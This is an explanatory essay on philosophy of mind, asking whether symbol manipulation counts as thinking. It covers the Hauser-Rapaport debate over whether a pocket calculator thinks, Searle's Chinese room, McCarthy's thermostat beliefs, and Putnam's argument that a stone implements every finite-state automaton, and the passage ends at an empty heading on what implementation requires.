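# Whether enough symbol manipulation amounts to thinking, and whether the answer puts minds everywhere

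## The question and the terms it uses

A pocket calculator and a person can both add 2 and 3 and get 5. Most people would say that the person had to think, if only for a moment, but few would say that the calculator did. Yet the calculator follows a procedure that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, which raises the question of what, if anything, the person has that the calculator lacks.

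A person doing a sum differs from a calculator in several ways that might explain why she is thinking and it is not. She knows what the numerals stand for and could check the answer by counting apples. She can choose a sum for herself and say what the result is good for. She is aware of doing the sum. She can also think about many other things, while the calculator only does arithmetic. Philosophers have treated one or another of these differences as decisive, and a few have concluded that none of them matters and that the calculator also thinks, in a small way.

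The question matters because of the computational theory of mind, the view that the mind literally is a computing system. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the idea goes back to Thomas Hobbes in the 17th century, took exact form after the mathematician Alan Turing analysed computation in 1936, and is now the main paradigm in cognitive science, though a contested one. If the theory is right, thinking is a kind of computing, and computers already do something of the same general sort, which raises the question of which of them think.

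### Symbol manipulation

Symbol manipulation means changing physical tokens, such as ink marks, voltages or beads on a wire, by rules that depend only on the tokens' form. Digital computers work this way. For example, a machine can add 2 and 3 in binary notation, which uses only the digits 0 and 1, so that 2 is "10" and 3 is "11". The machine works through the columns from the right with three rules. If a column holds a 0 and a 1, it writes 1. If a column holds two 1s, it writes 0 and carries a 1 to the next column. If a column holds only a carried 1, it writes 1. Here the right-hand column holds a 0 and a 1, so the machine writes 1. The next column holds two 1s, so it writes 0 and carries a 1, which it writes in the third column. The result is "101", which is binary for 5. Somebody who had never heard of binary could apply these rules, because they are about marks and not numbers, and the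 rules would work just as well on stars and crosses.

Turing's model of computation, the Turing machine, is hardly more complicated. A scanner moves along a tape divided into cells and reads one symbol at a time. Based on that symbol and the machine's current internal state, a table determines whether the scanner writes, erases or moves one cell, and which state the machine enters next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Turing argued that such a machine can replicate any step-by-step procedure a human could carry out on symbols, and almost all later writers have agreed. Programs that run payrolls, play chess or forecast the weather all manipulate symbols in this sense. So do neural networks, the webs of simple connected units behind much of modern AI, when they run on digital computers, even though many philosophers call them "non-symbolic".

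That disagreement depends on what "symbol" means. For Turing, a symbol only had to come from a finite set and be something the machine could write and erase. Other writers reserve the word for things that represent something. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle denied that computers manipulate symbols at all, because what they manipulate doesn't symbolize anything. Turing's thin sense is more useful for stating the question, because much of the argument is about whether the symbols mean anything to the machine. The thin sense also doesn't prejudge the answer. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also called *The Computational Theory of Mind*, points out that "formal" in "formal symbol manipulation" describes the manipulation, so the symbols may well have meanings even though the process doesn't depend on them.

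A program is abstract, so something physical has to carry it out. A physical system implements a computation when it actually carries that computation out. Silicon chips, water pipes and a clerk with a pencil can all implement the adding rules above. How strict the standard for implementation should be is a hard question, since on a loose enough standard even walls and buckets of water compute.

### Thinking and the words near it

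"Thinking" is the least precise word in the debate. Hauser and Rapaport's *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (2005) contains the most useful attempt to clarify it. The paper is the text of a 1991 exchange between the philosopher Larry Hauser, who argues that his calculator thinks, and the computer scientist William Rapaport. Rapaport describes a range from minimal thinking, which is having at least one mental ability, to maximal thinking, which is having all or most of them. Someone doing a sum is thinking in the minimal sense, whatever else she can or can't do. Hauser doubts that the word has two senses, but the distinction helps even those who agree with him, because "my calculator thinks" is a much weaker claim if it means minimal thinking than if it means maximal thinking.

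Four neighbouring words cause trouble, because writers move between them and "thinking" without always noticing.

Intelligence is a matter of performance, meaning how well a thing solves problems and over how wide a range. Turing considered the question of whether machines can think hopelessly vague. In 1950 he proposed replacing it with the Turing test, which checks whether a person conversing with an unseen machine can tell that it is a machine. Performance can't be what separates the person from the calculator in the opening example, because they do that task equally well, and the calculator is better at long multiplication.

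Understanding is grasping what something means. Searle allows that it comes in degrees. He said he understood English fully, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. He also said that his car and his adding machine understood nothing.

Intentionality is a technical term for being about something, and it has no special connection with intending. The belief that dogs bark is about dogs, and a thought can be about something that doesn't exist, such as Harry Potter. Marks on paper are also about things, though arguably only because people read them that way. Searle holds that any intentionality a computer's symbols have likewise depends on people, and belongs to the programmers and users.

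Consciousness, finally, is having experiences: there is something it is like to taste coffee, or to be stuck on a sum.

Searle himself shifted between these terms. His 1980 paper argued that running a program does not produce understanding of stories. By 2010 he was describing the same argument as a proof that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness or intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* objects that the original argument doesn't directly support this change. One could hold that a program creates understanding but not consciousness, or that a robot might have the consciousness of a dog but understand no language. A conclusion about one of these terms therefore needs further argument before it can be applied to another.

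### Three claims and the logic between them

Suppose that at least some symbol manipulation is thinking. How much of it is? There are three main answers:

- The unrestricted claim: all symbol manipulation is thinking.
- The threshold claim: any symbol manipulation is thinking once there is enough of it, or once it is fast enough.
- The restricted claim: only symbol manipulation of certain kinds is thinking, whatever its amount.

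Searle and others reject all three, because they hold that no symbol manipulation is enough for thinking.

How believable the unrestricted claim looks depends on which sense of thinking it uses. Some people will readily accept that the calculator has the single mental ability that minimal thinking requires, but nobody believes it has most of the abilities of a human mind, as maximal thinking requires.

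The threshold claim needs a measure, and the two obvious ones are amount and speed. Amount might mean the number of steps or the size of the memory, while speed means steps per second, so a slow machine can get through a great many steps if it runs for a thousand years. The claim also says that a large enough amount is *sufficient* for thinking. Many people believe that anything like human thought would take an enormous quantity of computing, but they need not accept the threshold claim, just as someone can believe that a novel needs thousands of words without believing that any text of that length is a novel.

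Much of the argument depends on the fact that "all thinking is symbol manipulation" does not entail "all symbol manipulation is thinking". All digestion is chemistry, but so are rusting and burning, which are not digestion. In the same way, symbol manipulation might be necessary for thinking without being sufficient. As Rapaport understands the computational theory of mind, all thinking is computing, but not all computing is thinking. He says he knows of nobody who has claimed that all computing is thinking.

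The two are easy to mix up. Rapaport points out that a sentence like "calculating is thinking" has at least three readings: that whatever calculates thinks, that whatever thinks calculates, and that calculating and thinking are the same thing. Only the third lets a reader infer either one from the other. Some statements of the theory do seem to allow both inferences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, the computer scientist Allen Newell held that being a physical symbol system, which the entry glosses as a physical computer, is both necessary and sufficient for thinking. Taken literally, that is very close to the unrestricted claim and is a counterexample to Rapaport's remark, though it is unclear how literally Newell meant it.

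Hauser thinks that anything that calculates is thinking, but he does not believe that thinking requires the ability to calculate. His cat cannot add, but she knows where her food bowl is and often wants to go out.

So a person can accept the computational theory of mind and have no view on whether calculators think. But if she holds that thinking is one sort of symbol manipulation among others, she ought to be able to say what sets it apart from the rest. A chemist can do this for digestion, which differs from rusting because it breaks food down into substances that a body can absorb. For thinking, there is no agreed answer.

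A person doing long division on paper is manipulating symbols and is also thinking, but it doesn't follow that she thinks *because* she manipulates symbols. Searle accepts that human brains implement any number of programs, and therefore that some digital computers think in a trivial sense. But he denies that anything thinks solely because it runs a program. The three claims are all about this stronger relation between symbol manipulation and thinking.

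### The Chinese room and strong AI

Searle's case for that denial is the best-known thought experiment in the field. He imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English for matching Chinese characters with other characters by shape alone. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to pass back answers, which are as good as a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

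The most common answer, called the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system that understands Chinese. The system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of characters. Searle responds that the man could memorise the rules and the characters and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. He would then contain the whole system, but he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger".

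Searle's argument about the man who memorises the rules has not persuaded everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole and Ned Block both hold that memorising them would produce something like two persons in one head, one who knows only English and one who knows only Chinese. The English speaker's ignorance would then be no evidence about the other. Jack Copeland denies that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, it follows that nothing in him does. He observes that parts of a person's brain may solve tensor equations to catch a cricket ball, even though the person couldn't solve them. This example shows a gap in Searle's reasoning, but it gives no positive reason to believe that anything in the man understands Chinese. Searle had the same complaint about the systems reply, which he said was supported only by the right answers coming out.

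Searle's target was a position he named strong AI, the view that running the right program, with the right inputs and outputs, is sufficient for having a mind. Ten years later, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, he stressed that according to strong AI a machine that meets these conditions *must* be thinking, not just that it might be. Because strong AI requires the right program, it is a form of the restricted claim, and its defenders don't have to accept that a calculator has a mind. Searle blurs this a little when he summarizes the view as the claim that thinking is "merely the manipulation of formal symbols", which a hasty reader could take to include every adding machine.

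If his argument works, it works against any program, because the story doesn't depend on what the rule book contains. It would then defeat all three claims. If it fails, the choice between them is still open.

Worry about panpsychism has done the most to move people between the three claims. Panpsychism is the view that mentality exists throughout nature or, in the looser sense common in this debate, that minds are absurdly common. If all symbol manipulation is thinking, then calculators and thermostats think, and on a loose enough standard of implementation so do stones. People who can't accept that, but still believe that thinking is symbol manipulation, have to give up the unrestricted claim. They usually require either more or faster symbol manipulation (the threshold claim) or the right kind (the restricted claim).

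## Whether a pocket calculator already thinks

A pocket calculator is a good test of the unrestricted claim because it does so little. The calculator in the 1991 exchange between Hauser and Rapaport belongs to Hauser, who calls it Cal. His argument about it is short:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore, Cal thinks.

Most people accept both premises when they first hear them. They readily say that calculators add, subtract, multiply and divide, and working out a sum is as good an example of thinking as any. Yet most also reject the conclusion that calculators think. If "calculating" means the same thing in both premises, the conclusion follows, so they have made a mistake somewhere.

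Hauser believes the mistake is the conviction that calculators don't think. He compares it to one held by the philosopher René Descartes, who wrote in 1646 that there was no reason to credit some animals with thought and not others, and that oysters and sponges were too imperfect for us to believe that they think. Hauser suspects that many people reason the same way about computers: if any computer has a mind, then pocket calculators do too, which seems absurd, so no computer has one.

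The obvious objection is that "calculating" has two meanings, and that Cal only does something that resembles what people do. The argument would then be like saying that banks lend money, the river has two banks, and so the river lends money. But it is hard to say what Cal's performance lacks. Hauser considers four candidates (consciousness, autonomy, intentionality and unity) and applies the same test to each. A standard for real thinking is unacceptable if, when applied evenly to people and machines, it implies that people don't think or that nobody can tell whether they do.

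### Consciousness

When a person works out 2 + 9, it feels like something to her. She may feel a moment of effort, or hear the numbers in her head. Presumably Cal experiences nothing like this. According to the objection, this experience is the essence of thinking, and a process without it only looks like thinking.

Hauser answers that people can observe only their own consciousness. If they relied on consciousness to decide what thinks, they would have to doubt whether their friends think. They don't doubt this, and they shouldn't, so they must be relying on something else.

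The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad comes close to accepting the sceptical result. He claimed that no test of behaviour gives even probable grounds for saying that something thinks, because private experience is the only evidence of consciousness. Hauser (1993) points out in *Reaping the Whirlwind* that this claim conflicts with Harnad's proposal to improve the Turing test by adding sensory and motor skills.

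But a critic can press the objection without going as far as Harnad, because what thinking is and how we detect it are different questions. A doctor may diagnose an infection from a fever, though the fever isn't the infection. Similarly, the critic can say that consciousness is essential to thinking, and that other people's behaviour and the similarity of their brains to her own are good evidence that they are conscious. Cal has no brain, and its behaviour consists of displaying correct answers. Hauser's reply therefore doesn't show that thinking is possible without consciousness.

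It isn't obvious that thinking requires awareness, so the critic still needs a reason to believe it does. Somebody who gives up on a crossword clue at night and finds the answer waiting in the morning seems to have done some of the work without being aware of it. Rapaport adds that the objection relies on an unstated assumption that calculating, unlike thinking, can happen without any subjective side. He thinks this is probably true but sees no evidence for it, since nobody knows what it would be like to be Cal.

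### Autonomy

People often say that computers can only do what we tell them to. A pocket calculator does nothing until somebody presses its keys, whereas a person can decide to do a sum, drop it halfway through, or wonder whether it was worth doing.

Hauser asks how people know that they are free. If they know by introspection, each person knows only that she herself is free, and the objection faces the same problem as the one about consciousness. Otherwise, it is unclear how they know at all. The objector would also have to show that some human acts are free in a strong sense and that no computer's act could ever be. Hauser has no idea how to show this without appealing to the feeling of freedom.

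Rapaport agrees and considers two things the complaint might mean. If it means that a computer's physical makeup and built-in procedures determine what it does, then people's makeup limits them too. If it means that computers are entirely predictable, it is false even of calculators. On many models, entering a number, pressing "×" and then pressing "=" repeatedly gives higher and higher powers of that number. The manual often doesn't mention this, and nobody deliberately programmed it in.

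A more modest kind of autonomy, which has nothing to do with free will, is the ability to set oneself problems. Anyone can observe whether a thing does this, so Hauser's reply doesn't apply to it, and Cal plainly can't do it. But it is a poor requirement for calculating, because a child who only does the sums her teacher sets is still calculating.

### Intentionality

Searle's version of this objection is that a computer's symbols mean something to us but nothing to the computer. Hauser asks what "to the computer" adds. If it only means that Cal has no conscious experience of calculating that 2 + 9 is 11, this is the consciousness objection again. To be a separate objection, it would have to rest on a difference that an outsider could check.

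He finds one in "Machines and the Mental", a 1985 address by the American philosopher Fred Dretske. As Hauser presents it, computers lack causal connections between signs and the things they signify. Suppose a computer stores a line of code for the rule that all dogs are animals. A person may believe the same thing, but seeing or hearing a dog can bring the word "dog" to her mind, while no dog ever causes the computer to produce its symbol. On this account, her word means dogs because her senses connect it to them, and the computer's symbol means nothing to the computer because it has no such connection.

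Hauser first answers that this standard is too strict when applied to people. Somebody blind from birth can know that fire engines are red, that red is a colour, and that colour is to sight roughly what tone is to hearing. She seems to mean red when she says "red", though she has never seen it. Hauser also cites Helen Keller, the American author who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. On Dretske's account, most of the words in Keller's books would mean something to her readers but nothing, or much less, to her, which Hauser considers absurd. He allows that a person may need some contact with the world through some of her words before any of them can mean anything, but Keller's case suggests that this contact can be quite limited.

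Rapaport is sympathetic but more careful, because Keller did have causal contact with things through touch. He later used her case to argue against the Chinese room, and that argument is still in dispute. In *Yes, She Was!* (2010), he defends it against Jason Ford's objection that Rapaport and Searle mean different things by "syntax" and "semantics". In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, David Chalmers asks more generally whether a thing without senses could think, with large language models in mind.

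Hauser's other answer to Dretske is about numerals, the symbols that matter for Cal. Numbers can't be seen or touched, so the numeral "2" can't get its meaning from causal contact with the number 2. Dretske's defender might say that a person means 2 by "2" only if she can use the numeral to count things, for example by reliably producing "2" when she sees a pair of objects. Hauser replies that she needn't count anything in the outside world. A person with no sensation of her surroundings could still count her breaths, or the times she carried a digit in a mental sum. If that is enough for her to mean 2 by "2", it is enough for Cal too, as long as Cal can count key presses or the number of times it has repeated a step.

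But Rapaport points out that Cal can't count either of these, because it is only a pocket calculator. He proposes a different link, which he credits to the computer scientist Stuart Shapiro. The numerals on Cal's keys and display connect to structures in its wiring, which serve as the numbers, and the "+" key connects to an internal operation of adding. Rapaport admits that the internal structures are arguably just more numerals, though he doesn't think this matters. It would matter to Dretske, because he wanted a link between symbols and the world, and this one links symbols to other symbols.

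Dretske's standard is also stricter than Hauser's summary of it suggests. Ansgar Beckermann's *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* (1989), an article on whether understanding meaning is the mark of the mental, quotes Dretske on a police dog trained to find marijuana. The smell of the drug produces a state in the dog's brain that makes it wag its tail. This state is causally linked to the marijuana it signifies, but Dretske still denies that the dog believes there is marijuana nearby, because the state's meaning doesn't explain the wagging. When Dretske himself smells marijuana and wags a finger, he says, the meaning does explain it. By this standard, counting key presses would not be enough for Cal to have beliefs.

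It is hard to see how a meaning could explain a movement. Dretske's example is a doorbell, whose ring means that somebody is at the door because rings and visitors are correlated. Exposure to that correlation changes how a person's nervous system responds to the sound. Beckermann objects that this is equally true of a dog that has learned to run to the kitchen when a bell signals food. If the dog's owner starts ringing the bell only when it rains, he says, the bell has a new meaning, but the dog still runs to the kitchen. The dog's behavior depends on the meaning it has learned to associate with the bell. Beckermann thinks people, too, must learn what a symbol means before its meaning can affect what they do.

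Under Beckermann's correction, dogs meet the requirement, which Dretske didn't want, but Cal might still fail it. The dog and the person both learned what the bell means, whereas Cal's wiring fixed how it treats "2" before anyone used it. Outsiders can check whether something learns, and people do learn, so a learning requirement would satisfy Hauser's test. It has the odd consequence that a creature born able to add would not really be adding, but it is still harder for Hauser to answer than the version he discusses.

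Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, also attacked the second premise directly, arguing that computers don't do arithmetic at all. He argued that they manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings, and that symbols are information only for something to which they are relevant. On this view, the person does the adding, using the calculator much as she uses a tin opener to open a tin. Rapaport considers a similar view of the abacus, that only the person using it calculates. He doesn't accept this for Cal, because he believes that anything executing a procedure for calculating is calculating. It seems relevant that a person has to move every bead of an abacus herself, while Cal carries digits automatically.

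### Unity

Philosophers since Plato have held that a mind is a single thing without parts. Few would now rest an argument on this, but a related objection is more plausible. Suppose a child can say "two and three is five" but can't count, compare two piles of apples or do any other sum. Most people would say she has learned a phrase but can't add. Perhaps an ability counts as mental only when it is accompanied by enough others. This would exclude a pocket calculator, which can only do arithmetic, but not Helen Keller, who couldn't see or hear but had many other mental abilities.

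Hauser answers with a second machine, his laptop, which he calls Sparky. A laptop is much more flexible than a calculator because it can run any number of programs. Suppose one of them makes Sparky emulate Cal, getting the same answers by the same steps. It would be strange to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't just because Sparky could be playing chess instead, since the chess program has no part in the sum. Hauser thinks that if a person also uses those steps, all three are adding in the same sense. He says the objector must explain how many other abilities are necessary, which ones, and above all why. He notes Dretske's own remark that we don't deny that people can love just because they can't do calculus.

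Hauser goes further and says that Cal needn't add the way people do. It is enough that a person could follow Cal's procedure by hand and would be calculating if she did. This claim is much less secure. Rapaport would say that a person who applied the binary adding rules to stars and crosses was calculating, even if she didn't know the rules were about numbers. He similarly says that a person who never learned to add is adding when she uses a calculator, if she knows which buttons to press. Searle would say that the person with the stars and crosses is only rearranging marks, like the man in the Chinese room. Hauser needs Searle to be wrong about this, and the example of Sparky doesn't show that he is.

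### Rapaport's two verdicts

When Rapaport first read Hauser's essay, he thought Hauser was obviously wrong, but his colleagues then convinced him that Hauser was right. Rapaport's comments try to explain both reactions by separating the different things the argument could mean.

He begins with "calculating", which could mean doing arithmetic, or could mean computing in general, which is carrying out any procedure that a Turing machine could carry out. Each of these can then be combined with the three readings of "calculating is thinking" that he distinguishes. His opinions of the results are as follows:

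| "Calculating is thinking" means that | if calculating is doing arithmetic | if calculating is computing of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| whatever calculates thinks | true for minimal thinking, false for maximal thinking | false |
| whatever thinks calculates | clearly false | true, but controversial |
| calculating and thinking are identical | unacceptable | unacceptable |

Hauser's argument needs only the claim that whatever does arithmetic thinks. It doesn't support the unrestricted claim that whatever computes thinks. A person could agree that Cal thinks, because arithmetic is a mental ability, but deny that a laptop thinks when it lays out a page, because page layout isn't one. Rapaport similarly says that Sparky's word processing isn't a mental ability, and that its various programs aren't connected with each other anyway.

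If "thinking" means minimal thinking, Rapaport accepts the argument as sound but doesn't find it very astounding. It shows that Cal does one of the things that count as thinking. He compares it to the claim that thermostats have beliefs, which he also accepts in a very weak sense of "belief".

Rapaport treats maximal thinking as roughly the same as being able to pass the Turing test. Being able to do arithmetic is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing, so the first premise and the conclusion are both false on this reading. Rapaport thinks that two of the four objections now succeed. The objection from intentionality does because Cal has no wider theory of arithmetic. It can't set its own problems or interpret its own answers, and it doesn't know what adding is. The objection from unity does because Cal has no other mental abilities for its arithmetic to connect with. Rapaport thinks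 neither limitation has to be permanent, since a computer could have both a full theory of arithmetic and other mental abilities.

The two men also disagree about which sense of "think" is the ordinary one. Hauser cites Descartes, who said that a thinking thing doubts, understands, affirms, denies, wills, imagines and senses. He also cites a dictionary whose entry for "think" includes judging, inferring and deciding. He counts doing any one of these as thinking. Rapaport objects that such definitions join their items with "and", so a thinking thing would have to do them all. Hauser is surely right about everyday speech. A person deciding what to have for lunch is thinking, even if she isn't doubting or imagining anything. But Descartes was describing what sort of thing a thinker is, and Hauser concedes that Descartes meant it to be capable of everything on the list.

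### How small a thinker could be

Rapaport imagines a series of ever simpler devices to explore how simple a calculator could be and still think, if Cal does. Cal Jr. can add but can't subtract, multiply or divide. If adding is part of calculating, Cal Jr. thinks. MiniCal can only add 2 and 3. Rapaport expects people's intuitions to falter here, but he says that someone who accepts Hauser's argument can consistently say that MiniCal thinks too.

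The next example is MicroCal, which he attributes to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. It is a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other. NanoCal is a piece of paper with "2 + 3 = 5" written on it. The examples after that are a book of mathematical tables, the text of Cal's program, and an encyclopedia.

Rapaport is tempted to say that the series has crossed a boundary somewhere, though he would find it hard to say exactly where. He suggests that the boundary lies between physical devices that execute programs and static things such as texts. That would put MiniCal among the devices and the cardboard among the static things.

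This suggestion is sensible because a card lying on a desk doesn't manipulate any symbols. But it doesn't rule out anything that does, so even MiniCal, which can do exactly one sum, still counts as thinking.

The boundary is also hard to apply. Suppose a small motor turns the card over when someone presses a button. The card and motor are then a physical device that goes from "2 + 3 =" to "5" without further help, which is all that MiniCal does. If this device is executing a program for adding, then so are many other simple mechanisms. If it isn't, then executing a program must involve more than getting from the right question to the right answer, and Rapaport hasn't said what else it involves.

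Rapaport compares this to asking whether viruses are alive. Humans and amoebae are clearly alive, viruses are doubtful, and crystals are more doubtful still. People used to believe that living things had a "vital spirit", but life turned out to be very complex chemistry. The comparison is helpful in one way, because it shows that a concept can be usable without a sharp boundary, just as people can be unsure about viruses without doubting that dogs are alive.

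The comparison with viruses may also make the question about Cal look easier than it is. Once biologists know how a virus reproduces, whether to call it alive is largely a decision about how to use the word. But Searle thinks that even if everyone agrees about how Cal's circuits work, there is a further fact about whether Cal's symbols mean anything to it, and no decision about the word "thinking" would settle that.

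### Hauser's rejoinder

Hauser denies that "thinking" has two senses. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a drinking glass. One could say that the lake contains water maximally and the glass minimally, but both contain water in the same sense. Similarly, Hauser trusts that he has more mental properties than his cat, but he takes both to think in the same sense. He argues that Rapaport's own spectrum, with people at one end and calculators near the other, fits badly with the idea that the word changes its meaning along the way. He also quotes Searle's principle against multiplying meanings beyond necessity, which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a word is ambiguous.

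Hauser also objects to using the Turing test as the standard. Cats, dogs, chimpanzees and porpoises would all fail it, so if thinking in the sense that people do requires passing it, no other animal thinks in that sense. Descartes would have accepted this, since he denied that animals had minds. But Searle, according to Hauser, accepts that cats and frogs have minds and is unsure only about grasshoppers.

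Hauser suspects that any other standard based on a thing's range of abilities may have the same problem, but this is less clear. A cat sees, remembers, wants things and finds its way home, so a standard could be low enough for a cat to pass and still too high for Cal.

Hauser argues best when he answers the charge that his conclusion is unexciting. Searle and Dretske both deny that a calculator has even one mental ability. If they are right, Cal doesn't think even minimally, so the claim that it does can't be trivial. But this is also where Hauser's argument most needs support, because to convince Searle and Dretske he has to show that Cal's numerals mean something to Cal. His case for that relied on Cal counting key presses, which it can't do.

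Hauser's comparison with the lake and the glass doesn't help him here, because everyone agrees that there is water in the glass, while people dispute whether Cal has any mental abilities at all. The comparison also creates a problem for him. If "thinks" has only one sense, then he is claiming that Cal does the same thing a cat does when it thinks, and people who find that hard to believe haven't misunderstood him.

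Thinkers might differ in how they think as well as in how much. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that if large language models think at all, they probably think only by association.

Rapaport could give up his two senses without losing much. He could still say that Cal has one mental ability and that people have many, and Hauser would agree. They disagree with each other mostly about a word, but they disagree with Searle and Dretske about whether doing arithmetic by rules is a mental ability at all. Hauser has shown that some of the usual reasons for denying that it is are weak, especially those that appeal to free will or to a wide range of other abilities. His replies don't remove the doubt about meaning. Even if Cal does think, it thinks because it does arithmetic, so extending the conclusion to every system that manipulates symbols requires another argument.

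## How the unrestricted claim leads to minds everywhere

The unrestricted claim goes far beyond calculators, because it covers anything that manipulates symbols, whether or not it does sums. Its critics argue that it puts minds everywhere. Their argument runs as follows:

1. All symbol manipulation is thinking.
2. Calculators and thermostats manipulate symbols.
3. Therefore, calculators and thermostats think.
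4. Every physical object manipulates symbols under some description.
5. Therefore, every physical object thinks.

If the argument stopped at line 3, minds would be far more common than most people believe, but mountains and clouds might still have none. Only line 5 is panpsychism in the strict sense. It depends on line 4 and on the assumption that manipulating symbols "under some description" counts as really manipulating them. Most of the dispute about stones is about that assumption.

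Line 2 is also less simple than it looks. A digital thermostat stores numerals and compares them, much as a calculator does. But an older thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, until it breaks an electrical contact and turns the heating off. This thermostat has symbols only if we count the open and closed positions of the contact as tokens. That seems natural enough, because the makers meant the contact to work as a switch. But it begins to treat ordinary physical states as symbols, and line 4 extends this to everything.

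### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", is the best-known defender of ascribing beliefs to thermostats. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine, if one does so conservatively. He wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and that most machines that can solve problems seem to have them. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints Searle's account of asking McCarthy what his own thermostat believed. McCarthy replied that it could believe three things about the room, namely that it was too hot, too cold or just right.

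McCarthy ascribed beliefs to machines because doing so can help people understand, predict or repair them. He didn't rely on the unrestricted claim. He admitted that nobody needs to talk of beliefs to understand a thermostat, which is simple and familiar, and that such talk helps most with things whose structure we know poorly. He included thermostats because he wanted his theory to cover the easy cases. Leaving them out, he said, would be like starting the number system at two because nobody needs zero or one for counting. He also ascribed mental qualities separately, so a machine could have beliefs without having beliefs about its beliefs, or solve problems without love or hate. This view is close to Rapaport's idea of minimal thinking.

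Searle thought that McCarthy's remark, if true, would be fatal to strong AI as a science of the mind. Such a science has to distinguish things that have minds from things that don't, and the difference has to lie in the things themselves. Otherwise anybody could choose to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. If thermostats, telephones and light switches have beliefs in the same sense that our spouses and children do, then minds are everywhere, and the theory has failed to explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, which is what we wanted to know.

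Searle also asked what it would take for the thermostat on the wall to have real beliefs. Beliefs have contents that can be true or false. People hold them strongly or weakly, and a belief can be nervous, dogmatic or superstitious. He thought it obvious that a thermostat has nothing like this. McCarthy could reply that a frog's beliefs, if it has any, are unlikely to be superstitious either, and that his piecemeal approach allows for beliefs that lack most of these features. But the question of content is harder to avoid, because it is unclear why the bent strip means "too cold in here" rather than "contact closed" or nothing at all.

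Searle openly offered no argument that thermostats lack beliefs. He treated it as one of the facts with which the study of the mind begins, so that any theory that denies it is false. This won't persuade anyone who doubts the fact. Searle's demand for an explanation of the difference between people and thermostats is more reasonable, but McCarthy can partly meet it by saying that people have vastly more beliefs, beliefs about beliefs, and many other mental qualities. However, he can't draw a sharp line between having a mind and having none, and Searle assumes that there must be one.

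Searle's examples of the stomach, heart and liver come from his answer to the systems reply. He said that, at some level of description, a stomach processes information and implements any number of programs. If having an input, an output and a program in between is enough reason to credit the Chinese room with understanding, it is enough for the stomach too. Objecting that a stomach takes in food and not information doesn't help, because the Chinese characters aren't information to the man in the room either.

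The stomach example is a good objection to the unrestricted claim, which does not exclude a stomach that implements a program. It is a weaker objection to strong AI, because some people think the Chinese room understands on the grounds that it answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker, which a stomach does not do.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett offered the fullest defence of McCarthy's way of speaking. A person takes what Dennett called the intentional stance when she predicts a thing's behaviour by asking what it would do if it were rational and had the beliefs and desires that suit its situation. A thermostat "believes" the room is at 17 degrees and "wants" it to be at 20, so we predict that it will turn on the heating. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, describes these predictions as independent of whether the beliefs really exist. Two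 people who ascribe the same beliefs to a robot will expect the same behaviour from it, even if only one of them thinks the beliefs are real.

Dennett held that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs, for people as well as for thermostats, so he didn't treat belief as only a manner of speaking. He also explained why this doesn't give beliefs to everything. Ascribing beliefs to a lectern, for example, adds nothing. One could predict that it will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but everybody already knew that it would stay put.

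Dennett's defence therefore supports line 3 but not line 1. On his account, a thermostat has beliefs because of how it behaves, and he doesn't have to say that it manipulates symbols. A stone has no beliefs because we can predict its behaviour perfectly well from physics alone. Someone who holds the unrestricted claim can't exclude the stone this way, because her test is whether symbol manipulation is going on inside it.

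### Putnam's stone and Searle's wall

Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, gave the most exact argument that it is. He had earlier done much to establish functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a pain because of its role in a system, whatever the system is made of. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he argued against the computational form of that view by offering a proof that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a table that gives the state that follows each one.

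Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof in detail. It is easiest to follow with a very small machine that has two states, A and B, and always switches from one to the other. Suppose that a stone is warming in the sun:

| Time | Temperature of the stone | State of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 20.0 °C | A |
| 12:01 | 20.1 °C | B |
| 12:02 | 20.2 °C | A |
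| 12:03 | 20.3 °C | B |

Let "A" stand for being at 20.0 or 20.2 degrees, and "B" for being at 20.1 or 20.3 degrees. The stone then goes from A to B to A to B, just as the machine's table requires. If the table required A, B, B, B instead, grouping the temperatures differently would produce that sequence. The same method works for a program with a million steps if the time is divided into a million moments.

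The method requires the stone never to be in the same state twice, because a repeated state might have to count as both A and B. A stone can return to the same temperature, so Putnam used its complete physical state instead. He argued that ordinary objects never repeat such a state because radiation and gravity from their surroundings are always affecting them.

Searle reached a similar conclusion, with less detail, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

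If Putnam and Searle are right, the restricted claim faces the same problem as the unrestricted one. Even if only one very special program produces thinking, a stone that implements every program implements that one too, so requiring the right kind of symbol manipulation excludes nothing. We would have to accept that stones have minds like ours or, as Putnam did, give up the idea that implementing the right program is enough for a mind.

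### What a real implementation requires

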